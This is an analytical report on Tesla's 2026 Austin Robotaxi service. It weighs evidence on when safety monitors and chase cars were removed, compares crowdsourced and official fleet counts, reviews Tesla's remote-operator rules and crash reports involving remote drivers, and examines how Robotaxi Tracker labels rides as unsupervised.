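Musk's phrase "just cars with no people in them" is also imprecise, since it fits the empty test cars of December better than a taxi with a rider in the back. Elluswamy's statement is clearer because he was talking about the service for public customers. Both men had an obvious interest in telling investors that the last visible human backup had gone, but a false statement would have been risky because any rider could have exposed it by filming through the rear window.

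According to Electrek, no rider had reported a monitor-free ride since the announcement. Riders therefore couldn't confirm Tesla's statement that week that it had stopped using chase cars.

The first good outside evidence came about six weeks later. The Road to Autonomy's staff got a monitor-free ride in mid-March after several tries, and wrote that they were alone in the Robotaxi and that "there was no chase car". They added this "for those who are wondering", so they had evidently thought to look. The newsletter was enthusiastic about Tesla's prospects, but it is easy to see whether a car is following. TeslaMagz, a fan site, also reported that by March passengers were describing trips without a chase car, but this adds little because it did not name them.

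Tegtmeyer's video remains the last dated sighting of a chase car. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* later warned that the cars "might still get tailed by a safety monitor in a separate car", but didn't report that anyone had seen this happen. Nobody outside Tesla appears to have documented the withdrawal of the chase cars as it happened, and one ride in March can't show that Tesla had stopped using them everywhere. It might still have used them to follow cars running new software, for example, or in a newly opened part of the city.

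This gap matters for the claim that Engadget reported in August, because the ride logs behind it are unlikely to show a chase car. Cost is the best reason to doubt that chase cars were still routine by then. Following all 54 cars in the August count would have cost Tesla more than keeping monitors in the passenger seats, because each chase car needs a second Tesla as well as at least one employee.

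## February to early August 2026: how many cars ran without a monitor

In the six months after the first public rides, Tesla announced new cities and a larger service area but never said how many of its cars ran without a monitor. It presumably keeps a count, because its cumulative deliveries include any unsupervised Robotaxis in commercial service, according to a footnote in the second-quarter update it filed with the US securities regulator. But Tesla gave only the combined total of 9.7 million vehicles there. Everyone else relied on Robotaxi Tracker, reporters who ordered rides, and a state register.

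### What each count included

Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* found roughly 42 Robotaxis listed for Austin in February. That count included cars with monitors and cars that seldom ran, and Electrek estimated that no more than two dozen were active in a given week. Over one 48-hour period, the service was available for only 19% of its operating hours. Tesla closed the service when it rained, so a wet morning could have lowered the figure a lot in such a short sample. In January, Musk had told investors that Tesla had "well over 500" cars in Austin and the Bay Area together, but independent trackers showed about 200.

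Very few of the Austin cars ran without a monitor. David Moss got one only after 58 tries, and Electrek reported that they ran in a narrow corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street. According to Jalopnik, volunteers had found eight such cars by March, and at least four of them had gone unseen for 30 days.

Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the launch of "unsupervised Robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April" but gives no number of cars. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* (2026) reported that volunteers had identified 25 cars running without a monitor across Austin, Dallas and Houston by the end of April, 17 of them active in the previous seven days. Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026) gave a cumulative total of 32 on 3 May, with 21 in Austin, five in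 Dallas and six in Houston.

Ten days later, the tracker's page for Austin showed 27 unsupervised cars and 48 cars that carried riders, plus 56 inactive ones, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing*. The 48 is credible, because Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* cited a presentation in which city officials had put the fleet at about 50. The Reuters article also noted that some of the cars still had monitors. The 27 were probably all the cars ever seen without a monitor in Austin, so fewer may have been running that week. CleanTechnica described them as "on the road today", but its figures for Dallas and Houston match the ones that Dallas Express had labelled cumulative.

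Electrek made a similar mistake in late May, when it reported that the unsupervised fleet had shrunk from 25 cars to 20. The 25 were all the cars ever seen, while the 20 were only those active in the past week. The comparable figure for late April was 17, so by that measure the fleet had grown by three. Electrek also cited the tracker's chart, which peaked around the start of April, so the fleet may really have shrunk since then.

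It found a much steeper fall in active cars of every kind, from 165 in April to 34. About three-quarters of the fall was in the Bay Area. Part of the overall fall may be real, but a crowdsourced count also drops when volunteers stop logging rides. Volunteers have little reason to keep looking for cars without monitors in the Bay Area, where every car has a driver.

Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* put the number of active unsupervised cars at 14 in mid-June. Electrek's *Tesla says ‘Robotaxi’ is expanding* (2026) put it at about 21 in late July, with about 17 of those in Austin. The July article also states that Austin alone peaked at around 25 in April, but that figure covered three cities. From late April to late July, the active fleet without monitors stayed at roughly 14 to 21 cars. A few cars being in the workshop, or the volunteers being less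 active for a week, could account for most of the change.

By early August the tracker showed 28 unsupervised cars across six markets. Engadget dated that figure to the week before its 20 August article, while Internet Info Agency's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Now Operating Fully Without Safety Drivers* (2026) dated it to "earlier this summer". The date matters because some of the tracker's figures were later found to lag behind the fleet.

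The Texas register counts registered cars, which need not be in service. It listed 42 Teslas at the end of May, against 577 cars for Waymo, according to EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026). By 9 June it listed 59 Teslas, which a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal called the "entire robotaxi fleet". That figure is best read as an upper limit on the number in service in Texas.

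| Date in 2026 | Cars | What the figure counts | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 42 | All cars listed, with or without a monitor | Austin | Electrek |
| March | 8 | Unsupervised only, ever seen | Austin | Jalopnik |
| Late April | 25 | Unsupervised only, ever seen | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Electrek |
| Late April | 17 | Unsupervised only, active in the past week | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Electrek |
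| Mid-May | 48 | Cars carrying riders, with or without a monitor | Austin | CleanTechnica |
| Mid-May | 27 | Unsupervised only, probably ever seen | Austin | CleanTechnica |
| Late May | 20 (14 in Austin) | Unsupervised only, active in the past week | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Electrek |
| 9 June | 59 | Cars on the state register, active or not | Texas | Insurance Journal |
| Mid-June | 16 | Active in the past week, with or without a monitor | Austin | Electrek |
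| Late July | About 17 | Unsupervised only, active | Austin | Electrek |
| Early August | 28 | Unsupervised only, active | Six markets in Texas and Florida | Engadget |

### The announcement of 3 June

On 3 June, Tesla's Robotaxi account posted "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area," according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Until then, riders could order a Robotaxi across much of the city, but the cars without monitors stayed in a small part of South Austin, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026). The service area also changed for the first time since October 2025. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) quotes Teslarati's report that the area had more than doubled and now included the airport, Tesla's factory, and suburbs such as Pflugerville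 and Manor.

The fan site Tesla Oracle, in *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service to the entire Austin Metro Area*, put the new area at more than 4,000 square miles. Electrek and CleanTechnica both reported 20 unsupervised cars in Austin that day. Electrek also gave the Austin figure as 14 in the same article, which fits its breakdown from the week before, where 20 was the total for all three cities.

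The post covered where the monitor-free cars could go but did not mention the cars that still had monitors. Tesla Oracle's report on the announcement described a service that used both supervised and unsupervised Model Ys. Elluswamy's post about the change was no clearer. Bloomberg could not establish whether every Robotaxi now ran without a monitor, and Tesla did not respond to its request for comment.

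A Bloomberg reporter took ten rides in Austin in the weeks before 11 June, and three of them had a monitor in the front seat. Some or all of those three rides may have come before the announcement. Even if they all came after it, ten rides are too few to estimate precisely what share of the fleet's rides had a monitor, which could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Electrek's mid-June figures are better evidence because they cover a week after the announcement. The tracker then showed 26 active cars in Texas, 14 of them without a monitor, so the other 12 still had one. Dallas and Houston had only ten active cars between them, so at least two of the cars with monitors must have been in Austin. This assumes that the tracker's labels were current, but a car may have stayed listed as supervised until a volunteer rode in it again.

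On 22 June, the first anniversary of the service, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt posted that the Austin fleet was now unsupervised. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, repeated the claim. If Merritt was right, Engadget's August report was two months late. But neither source gave a count, and Tesla's July update, as quoted by EVWire (2026), listed Austin among six cities labelled "Ramping unsupervised". That label fits a fleet still in transition better than one that had finished removing its monitors.

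### Long waits on a large map

Tesla can redraw the service area without adding a single car, and riders pay for the difference in waiting time.

Reuters had measured those waits before the June expansion. For three weeks in April, a reporter in Austin checked the app eight times a day, from morning through evening, for a total of 168 checks if none were missed. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks. No car was available on 27% of the checks.

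The test's strength is that it followed a fixed schedule, whereas frustrated customers tend to remember and post about their worst evenings. Reuters did not say where in the city the reporter was, or whether a check that found no car counted as a long wait. The test covered the service as a whole, so it can't show how many cars had monitors.

In May, Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* (2026) cited the Reuters results alongside an availability figure of "below 20%". That figure conflicts with the Reuters results, which found a car on 73% of checks. It resembles the tracker's two-day reading from February. Reuters' three-week test is better evidence of availability in the spring.

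A rough calculation shows why a service can expand its area without breaking down. If *n* free cars are scattered at random over an area *A*, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is about ½√(*A*/*n*). With 20 free cars in 500 square miles (a round number for illustration), that is 2.5 miles. Doubling the area raises it to 3.5 miles, about 40% more. But if 15 of the 20 cars are busy, the distance in the original area is 5 miles. Real cars follow roads and cluster where demand is, but the calculation suggests that the shortage of free cars mattered at least as much as the size of the service area.

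Robotaxis may also be unable to reach some places inside the boundary. In Dallas, one left a Reuters reporter in a car park 15 minutes' walk from City Hall. A support agent said the area was "restricted", although it was within Tesla's published service map. The Austin map could have had similar gaps, in which case monitor-free cars did not serve everywhere the June post implied.

On the earnings call of 22 July, an analyst asked why Tesla did not build up Austin before adding more cities. Elluswamy replied that the company wanted to prove that its software works in many places with little effort for each one, according to Tesla's transcript (2026). Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, added that Tesla preferred to sort out problems in a smaller fleet first. The same reasoning could apply to the suburbs of Austin, where 20 cars meet more kinds of road than they would downtown. This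 is a sensible way to test software, and it also gives Tesla launches to publicize, such as those in Tampa and Orlando the day before the call.

### Why the fleet stayed small

Musk had given investors his main explanation on 22 April. He said the limiting factor was "really rigorous validation, making sure things are completely safe", and that Tesla did not want a single accidental injury (Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)).

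An investor had asked why, if validation was the bottleneck, Tesla didn't put thousands of cars on the road with safety drivers and finish sooner. Elluswamy answered that most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Tesla has a separate test fleet across the country, and when a driver in one of those cars intervenes, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. Tesla also collects data from customers who use Full Self-Driving. On this account, the monitor-free cars in Austin were more a result of the validation than a source of it, which would explain why Tesla saw no need for many of them.

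Later in the same call, Musk said much of what limited wider deployment was "not safety issues, but convenience issues". He said cars became "paranoid" and got stuck, or hesitated to cross railway lines. One group of Robotaxis waited in a long queue to turn left behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. Others kept circling a block because roadworks had closed a street on their route.

Electrek argued that these were really safety limits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Bloomberg that they probably showed the technology was not ready. The two explanations, safety and nuisance, are closer than Musk made them sound, because a car that stops at a railway crossing when it can't tell whether the line is clear avoids a danger but also creates a nuisance. Tesla could make the car stop less often, but would then have to show that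 it was still safe.

A stuck car with no monitor on board also needs help from outside. An Electrek reader guessed that Tesla was short of remote staff rather than cars. That would explain the small fleet too, but Tesla does not publish the staff numbers that could confirm it.

In July, Musk again discussed safety and called the "march of nines" the only real constraint. A system that is 99.9% reliable fails once in 1,000 attempts, and each additional nine makes failures ten times rarer. Musk's ideal, 99.999999%, allows one failure in 100 million. He did not say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else, so nobody outside Tesla can tell how close the Austin cars were to that ideal.

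Software was the other reason for delay. Musk said in April that it would be wrong to expand to a very large scale before version 15 of Full Self-Driving, because Tesla already knew that version would be safer. By July, according to Elluswamy, the Robotaxis were running early builds with about 40% of the planned improvements.

### 380,000 miles and "zero notable incidents"

Elluswamy told investors on the July call that Tesla had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities, with "zero notable incidents". Paying customers had traveled a total of 2.5 million miles, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). About 600,000 of those miles were driven in 2025, based on Electrek's reading of Tesla's chart. So in 2026, about one paid mile in five had no Tesla employee in the car. An unknown share of the rest was driven in the Bay Area.

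Musk said on the call that miles were growing by more than 10% a week. Electrek objected that Tesla's chart showed no growth, with about 900,000 paid miles in each of the first two quarters. Both could be right if Musk meant unsupervised miles, because the chart also includes rides with a driver or monitor, and a drop in those could have offset the increase.

The growth rate can also be used to check the fleet counts. If unsupervised miles rose by exactly 10% a week for the 26 weeks from 22 January, a total of 380,000 implies about 38,000 in the last week. Divided among the 21 active cars that Electrek reported, that is about 260 miles per car per day. A car that hardly ever stops could manage this, and Elluswamy said the cars were in "mostly continuous operation". But the figure is high enough that volunteers may have missed some of the cars.

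Elluswamy did not define "notable" or give a threshold for damage or injury. In April he had claimed "zero incidents". In July he added that any reports involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". So there had been collisions, and Tesla left them out because another driver had hit a stopped Robotaxi. It is unclear whether a crash with a remote employee in control would count against the "unsupervised" record. He also did not say when the count of miles began or whether it included trips with no passenger.

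The 18 crash reports that Tesla had filed with the federal safety regulator by mid-June don't necessarily contradict the claim, because they also covered cars with monitors. Some outside evidence suggests that the cars caused no serious harm. Lieutenant William White, who oversees automated vehicles for the Austin police, told Reuters in May that Tesla had had no major crashes in the city. He also said that the cars had consistently driven 5 mph over the limit on test rides in 2025, which a count of incidents would not include.

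Even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would prove less than Elluswamy suggested. Zero incidents in that distance would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one per 127,000 miles. An average human driver crashes about once every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla data cited by Electrek. To show with the same confidence that its cars crash less often, Tesla would have needed almost 690,000 miles without a crash, using the same definition of a crash as it used for human drivers.

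## Remote staff who can advise or drive the cars

When a Robotaxi with no monitor on board gets stuck, a remote Tesla employee has to get it moving again. Tesla explained how this works in a letter to Senator Markey dated 26 March 2026. Markey had sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven self-driving vehicle companies on 3 February (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Tesla's order of escalation

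Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy and business development, wrote in Tesla's letter that remote staff help only when the driving software or a rider requests it. Staff watch a queue of requests, and an internal system assigns them to a car, so they do not connect to cars at will. Riders who request help can talk to the employee by audio. If the software requests help, the employee can advise it or change the car's path. The employee can also send single commands, such as rebooting a system, unlocking the doors, changing the destination, or "nudging" the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed.

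The employee may drive the car directly only when everything else has failed. Steakley called this "the final escalation maneuver". The car must be moving at 2 mph or less and the software must grant access before the employee can take over, and the car's speed is then limited to 10 mph. Steakley wrote in another answer that direct control begins only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. Tesla's system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Direct control is meant to get a car out of an awkward position without waiting for the police or a Tesla field worker to move it.

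The remote staff are Tesla employees in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, and the Palo Alto team backs up the Austin service. Markey had also asked how many people worked at each site, but Steakley did not give a number.

Tesla answered 10 of the 14 questions. It skipped those about how often remote staff step in, how long signals take to travel between car and employee, which crashes or near misses remote staff had contributed to, and what internal rules they follow, including how many cars each of them covers. Steakley wrote that answering would reveal trade secrets. That is a plausible reason to withhold staffing ratios, but a weaker one for crashes, which Tesla had to report to the federal regulator anyway. By then, two Robotaxis had already crashed under remote control, though this was not yet public.

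The delay matters more for Tesla than for the others because its remote staff can steer the cars. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time, enough to reach a kerb that looked a safe distance away on the employee's screen. The car travels further while the employee reacts.

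| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay given to Markey's office |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery function | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
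| Aurora | No | None given |

Aurora, the truck company, had a better reason for omitting the figure. Interiano told Markey that an Aurora truck has to stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the motorway. Tesla's software is also supposed to manage without help, but once a Tesla employee is steering, a delayed image or command directly affects where the car goes.

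### Waymo's advice and its 2 mph function

Waymo's staff offer advice that the software may reject. In its reply to Markey, Waymo described a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. The company added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an employee answers.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. At that ratio, hidden human drivers could be operating at most a tiny share of the fleet at once. The same two numbers from Tesla would greatly clarify how much its cars depend on remote staff.

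Waymo's rule against remote driving has one partial exception. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo told Markey in February that it had never used this function outside training.

Software that can refuse bad advice may still follow it, so remote advice can also cause a dangerous manoeuvre, even though no human touches the controls. Markey's office pointed to a case in which, according to federal investigators, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote employee gave the car wrong information.

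Markey's office also wrote that every company had claimed its software would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's letter contains no such claim, though Tesla may have made one in its later correspondence with the office. In the letter, Steakley wrote only that remote actions take place within a "carefully validated safety envelope", meaning limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection. Limiting a car's speed is different from giving its software the ability to refuse an order.

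None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff step in. Motional came closest, telling Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Because the total number of interactions is unknown, these shares show that the software got better at handling such obstacles but not how often remote staff still step in.

Markey's office considered Tesla's refusal especially concerning because Tesla's staff can drive the cars. That seems right, since a company whose staff only advise is withholding how often its software requested advice, but Tesla is also withholding how often a human took over the driving. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the use of remote staff across the industry, but accepted that such staff "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

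### Three crashes with a remote driver

The first specific cases came from crash reports, which operators of automated cars file with NHTSA and which include a written narrative. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to withhold every narrative as confidential. In May 2026 it released all 17 it had filed, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarised them. All 17 crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, with a safety monitor in the car. Human drivers caused many of them by running into a stationary Tesla, but in two cases a remote employee was driving the Tesla.

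In July 2025, a Robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and did not move on, so the monitor asked for support. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The car carried no passengers, but Tesla reported a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment, so the injured person was presumably the monitor.

The January 2026 crash began similarly. The monitor asked for help with navigation while the car was stationary, and a remote driver took over and drove straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. The car again carried a monitor but no passenger, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch.

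Engadget reported that the monitor was behind the wheel in both cars. That is doubtful for July 2025, when Tesla's monitors in Austin normally rode in the front passenger seat. It is also hard to see why anyone would have called for a remote driver if the monitor could have driven the car away.

Both speeds are just under the 10 mph limit that Steakley later described. The limit probably kept the damage small, but neither it nor the monitor prevented the crashes. At 8 mph a car travels about 3.6 metres a second, so a monitor who trusted the remote driver would have had little time to notice the mistake and stop the car.

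In both cases, the monitor asked for help. Steakley mentioned requests only from the software and from riders, which makes sense for a service without monitors but leaves out how these two takeovers began. Without a monitor, the software has to recognise that it is stuck, or the rider has to call support.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, about a month after Tesla started service there. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. As a remote employee guided it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, damaging only property. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reported that this was the first of Tesla's 22 crash reports to list a remote operator as the driver or operator type.

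Electrek's account doesn't establish whether a monitor or a passenger was in the Houston car. Tesla's use of the remote code may mean there was no monitor, since it could otherwise have entered an in-vehicle operator, but this is a guess. It is also uncertain whether the remote employee was steering. Tesla wrote that the employee "continued to recover the vehicle", which at 2 mph could have been a series of nudges.

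Electrek compared the crash with Waymo's recovery function, which it thought was meant for "almost exactly the Houston scenario". The speed is the same, but Waymo built its function to clear a lane on a fast road, and Tesla's employee was trying to get a car out of a dead end. The more important difference is that Tesla's staff can choose any steering angle, while Waymo's cannot.

### Why the crashes do not give a rate

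Electrek observed that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeated the point in November in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. This is true only because of how NHTSA collects the reports. Companies have to report certain crashes, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS) and Level 2 Advanced Driver*, so if a remote driver moves a car past a fallen branch and hands it back to the software, Tesla has nothing to file.

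Tesla does not disclose the number of takeovers, so outsiders cannot calculate how often remote driving goes wrong. The number of known crashes had risen by late November. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts five Tesla crashes with a remote driver, three of them since 22 January 2026, when Tesla began to offer rides without monitors. Motorhead is a newsletter by Brad Munchen, a critic of Tesla, but the count comes from Tesla's own crash narratives.

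Motorhead also put the distance driven without monitors at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. If remote staff took over once every 1,000 miles, there would have been about 2,000 takeovers, and three crashes would mean that one in 670 ended in a crash. If they took over only once every 100,000 miles, there would have been about 20 takeovers, and one in seven would have ended in a crash. The three crashes are therefore consistent with either frequent use of fairly competent remote drivers or rare use of bad ones.

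The Houston crash is weak evidence that there were other remote recoveries. Electrek cited a count of just three active cars in that city. If one of so few cars crashed during a remote recovery within weeks of the launch, other recoveries had probably gone well. Still, Electrek was wrong to treat the crash as evidence of "how often these cars need a human to bail them out", because a single crash could have been bad luck.

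Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that two other companies, Waymo and Zoox, had filed since 2021. This supports the companies' statements that their remote staff don't drive the cars, but it can't show whether remote advice contributed to any of the crashes.

### Who was driving, according to the form

The form's fixed fields do not reliably show who was in control. Tesla listed the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes that Motorhead counted, even though each narrative described a remote human driver. This is not necessarily dishonest, because a crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Software that has just handed over to a person can therefore still appear as engaged.

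The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact. It also asked for the operator field to separate remote driving from remote assistance. The remote category currently covers anyone outside the car who is capable of driving it remotely, whether or not they were doing so when it crashed.

Companies also fill in the fields themselves and sometimes get them wrong. NHTSA found that some had reported supervised Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and it is working with them on corrections. In its report on a June 2026 crash in an Austin car park, Tesla wrote in the narrative that the Model Y had come to a stop before an SUV reversed into it, but entered "Backing" in the field for movement before the crash.

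According to Motorhead's article, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in two of the five reports, and the remote driver appears only in the narrative. Those two reports are almost certainly for the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes in Austin, because Electrek found that no report before Houston had the remote code. If so, Tesla did mark a remote operator for the two newer crashes. Motorhead does not give a place or month for either, so it is unclear whether they happened in Austin, or in August or later.

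Across all its cities, Tesla reported nine crashes of cars without monitors in August and six in September. At most two of those 15 can be the newer remote-driver crashes, and Tesla described no remote driver in the others. If the narratives are complete, this is fairly good evidence that remote staff were seldom driving when a car without a monitor crashed.

The Austin crashes still can't be examined one by one, because Motorhead's published totals do not break down the operator field by city. Even with a full list, an empty operator field would not show for certain that software was driving. An empty field is expected when software drives a car with no monitor, but the earlier Austin reports show that a remote driver may have been involved even when the remote code is missing. The narrative, which Tesla now releases, is a better source than the operator field.

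A car's speed can sometimes rule out remote driving. In September 2026 a Robotaxi in Dallas with two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A remote employee working within Tesla's 10 mph limit could not have been driving it. Speed can't rule out remote driving in slow crashes, such as the 5 mph one in Austin that Loynds mentions, which involved a Cybercab and left someone needing hospital care. If the car's speed can be read or estimated, the same check would work on riders' videos, including the one The Next Web described of a Robotaxi driving through plastic bollards in August.

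### Engadget's "remote human drivers"

In its August article on the Austin fleet, Engadget warned that some rides that had appeared unsupervised "were actually connected to remote human drivers". It said this had become known earlier in the year but gave no source.

The most likely basis is Tesla's letter. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* had covered the letter after a report in Wired, and correctly described remote driving as something Tesla's staff are allowed to do in rare cases. Tesla disclosed in the letter that it permits this, but did not identify any ride on which an employee had done it.

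The crash narratives don't support the remark much better. The two Austin cars each had a monitor on board and no passengers, and would not have looked unsupervised to anyone who saw the monitor. The Houston car may have had nobody from Tesla inside, but it is also unknown whether it had a rider. Other monitor-free rides may well have included a short remote takeover that ended without a crash. Such a ride would be consistent with the letter, but nobody has documented one.

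"Connected to" is also vague. It could mean only that staff who can take over are available during the ride, which is true of the service in general and was worth telling readers who might take "unsupervised" literally. But many readers will think it means that a person at a desk was secretly driving while the company pretended the software was.

Tesla's letter, Markey's report and the crash narratives contain no evidence that remote staff drive the cars for whole trips. Tesla told Senator Markey that remote drivers are limited to 10 mph, and a Robotaxi carrying a rider across Austin at ordinary traffic speeds goes much faster than that. If a person were driving it remotely throughout, Tesla would have misled Markey about that limit, the order of escalation and the queue of requests.

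Driving the cars remotely would also be expensive. Remote staff work about 7.5 hours of each shift at their screens, according to Steakley. If the 54 cars in the August count each ran for 15 hours a day, Tesla would need 108 shifts a day to drive them all remotely, which would save no labour compared with leaving a monitor in every car. The cost makes continuous remote driving unlikely but not impossible, since Tesla could afford it for the sake of appearances.

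A more realistic worry is that takeovers are short but common. A remote employee might move cars out of tight pick-up spots or around roadworks many times a day, always below 10 mph and after the software had stopped. Tesla calls such takeovers rare, but "rare" could mean once in 100 trips or once in 100,000. Tesla could easily give a more precise figure, because Steakley wrote that it logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

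## August 2026: a count of 170 rides in 54 cars

Engadget took its main claim from The Verge's *Tesla Robotaxis appear to go fully unsupervised in Austin*. The Verge got it from Ethan McKanna, whose Robotaxi Tracker relies mostly on riders. The origin of Engadget's remark about remote drivers is much less clear.

Press coverage went slightly further than McKanna's log, which recorded 170 rides without a monitor. The Verge concluded that the city's service "appears to have finally gone fully driverless", and Engadget that "all vehicles in the city" seemed to be driving autonomously. The Next Web left "appears" out of its headline but kept it in the text. These are reasonable readings, but the log covers only the cars that someone rode in and logged.

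IT Home, a Chinese technology site, summarised The Verge's article on 20 August and gave the same figures as The Next Web, so both probably reported The Verge's figures correctly. Their agreement adds no evidence about the cars, because all these articles are based on what McKanna told The Verge.

McKanna also said that "Austin has seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now", and that cars whose licence plates the tracker had listed as supervised were now giving rides without a monitor. He added that roughly 30 driverless Teslas had been running in Dallas and Houston over the past week.

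The plates are the most informative of these details. If Tesla had only added new monitor-free cars, the cars with the old plates would still have had an employee inside. A plate that moves from the monitored group to the monitor-free group suggests that Tesla was taking monitors out of cars it already had.

### What riders log and what software collects

McKanna first built the tracker to measure how often the service was available. He was a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University when he reverse-engineered Tesla's Robotaxi app to do this, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. Software still collects the waiting times by checking Tesla's service from fixed points in each area about once a minute. It counts a point as available only if it gets back a waiting time in minutes.

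People supply most of the rest, and Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, a page last updated in April 2026, describes how. Someone who spots a new car submits its plate number with at least one photo, and an administrator checks the plate's format, reviews the photo and removes duplicates. To log a ride by hand, a signed-in user picks the plate from the list of known cars, enters the distance and service area, and uploads a screenshot or photo. An administrator then checks that the car exists, that the distance and date are plausible, and that the picture supports the entry.

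The site deletes the picture after approval to protect the user's privacy, so nobody can check later who was in the front seats during an August ride.

The Next Web reported that by August Robotaxi Tracker drew mainly on users whose rides its app logged automatically, plus other crowdsourced and public information. The tracker advertises an iPhone app feature called "Auto-Sync Rides". The April page describes only rides that users enter by hand, so McKanna's published method does not explain how most of the 170 rides got into the log.

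Automatic logging makes it harder for riders to leave out rides that disappointed them. An enthusiast hoping for an empty car might not bother to enter a ride with an employee in the front, but the app should record it like any other. Automatic logging doesn't correct for bias in who chooses to install the app.

The waiting times also give a rough estimate of the number of cars, without anyone having to take a ride. The software converts each waiting time into a radius, the distance a car could cover in that time. The upper bound is the smallest number of cars that could reach every point, and the lower bound is the largest number of points of which no two could share a car. The published figure is the geometric mean of the two, so bounds of 4 and 9 would give 6. This figure would have been a useful check on McKanna's 54 cars, but neither Engadget nor The Next Web reported it, and you can't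 tell from a waiting time whether the car that arrives has a monitor.

### How a ride gets its label

The *Methodology* page doesn't give a rule for calling a ride unsupervised, and its list of what a user enters for each ride has no field for a safety monitor. A phone can record where a trip began, where it ended and how far it went, but not whether an employee was sitting in the front. Somebody has to supply that fact, unless McKanna found it in the data that Tesla's app receives.

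The label probably applies to the car. In February, Robotaxi Tracker's App Store listing announced a badge for "unsupervised passenger vehicles" and a filter to find them. McKanna's remark about plates that used to count as supervised also fits a label assigned by plate.

This works well if each car either always has a monitor or never has one. But suppose a rider finds a Model Y's front seats empty on 7 August, and an administrator marks the car as unsupervised. Five days later, Tesla puts an employee back in the car to check new software, and another user's phone logs a trip in it. Unless that user reports the employee, the trip may well count as unsupervised too.

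In the worst case, the log contains only 54 observations of empty front seats, one for each car, and the other 116 rides inherited their car's label. The evidence is probably better than that, because users who follow the tracker closely would have noticed a safety monitor, and some would surely have complained that the badge was wrong.

Out-of-date labels probably caused the opposite error earlier in the summer, when cars could stay on the supervised list after their monitors had gone. McKanna told The Verge that some of the site's figures had been lagging, which seems to describe this problem. Once most cars are labeled unsupervised, the same delay hides any monitors who return.

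### From 28 cars to 54

McKanna's count of 54 cars in Austin alone was almost twice the 28 that the tracker had shown across six markets a week earlier. He said that he had changed the tracker's sources, and that more cars were running without monitors than it had shown. So part of the increase came from the change in sources rather than from more cars running without monitors.

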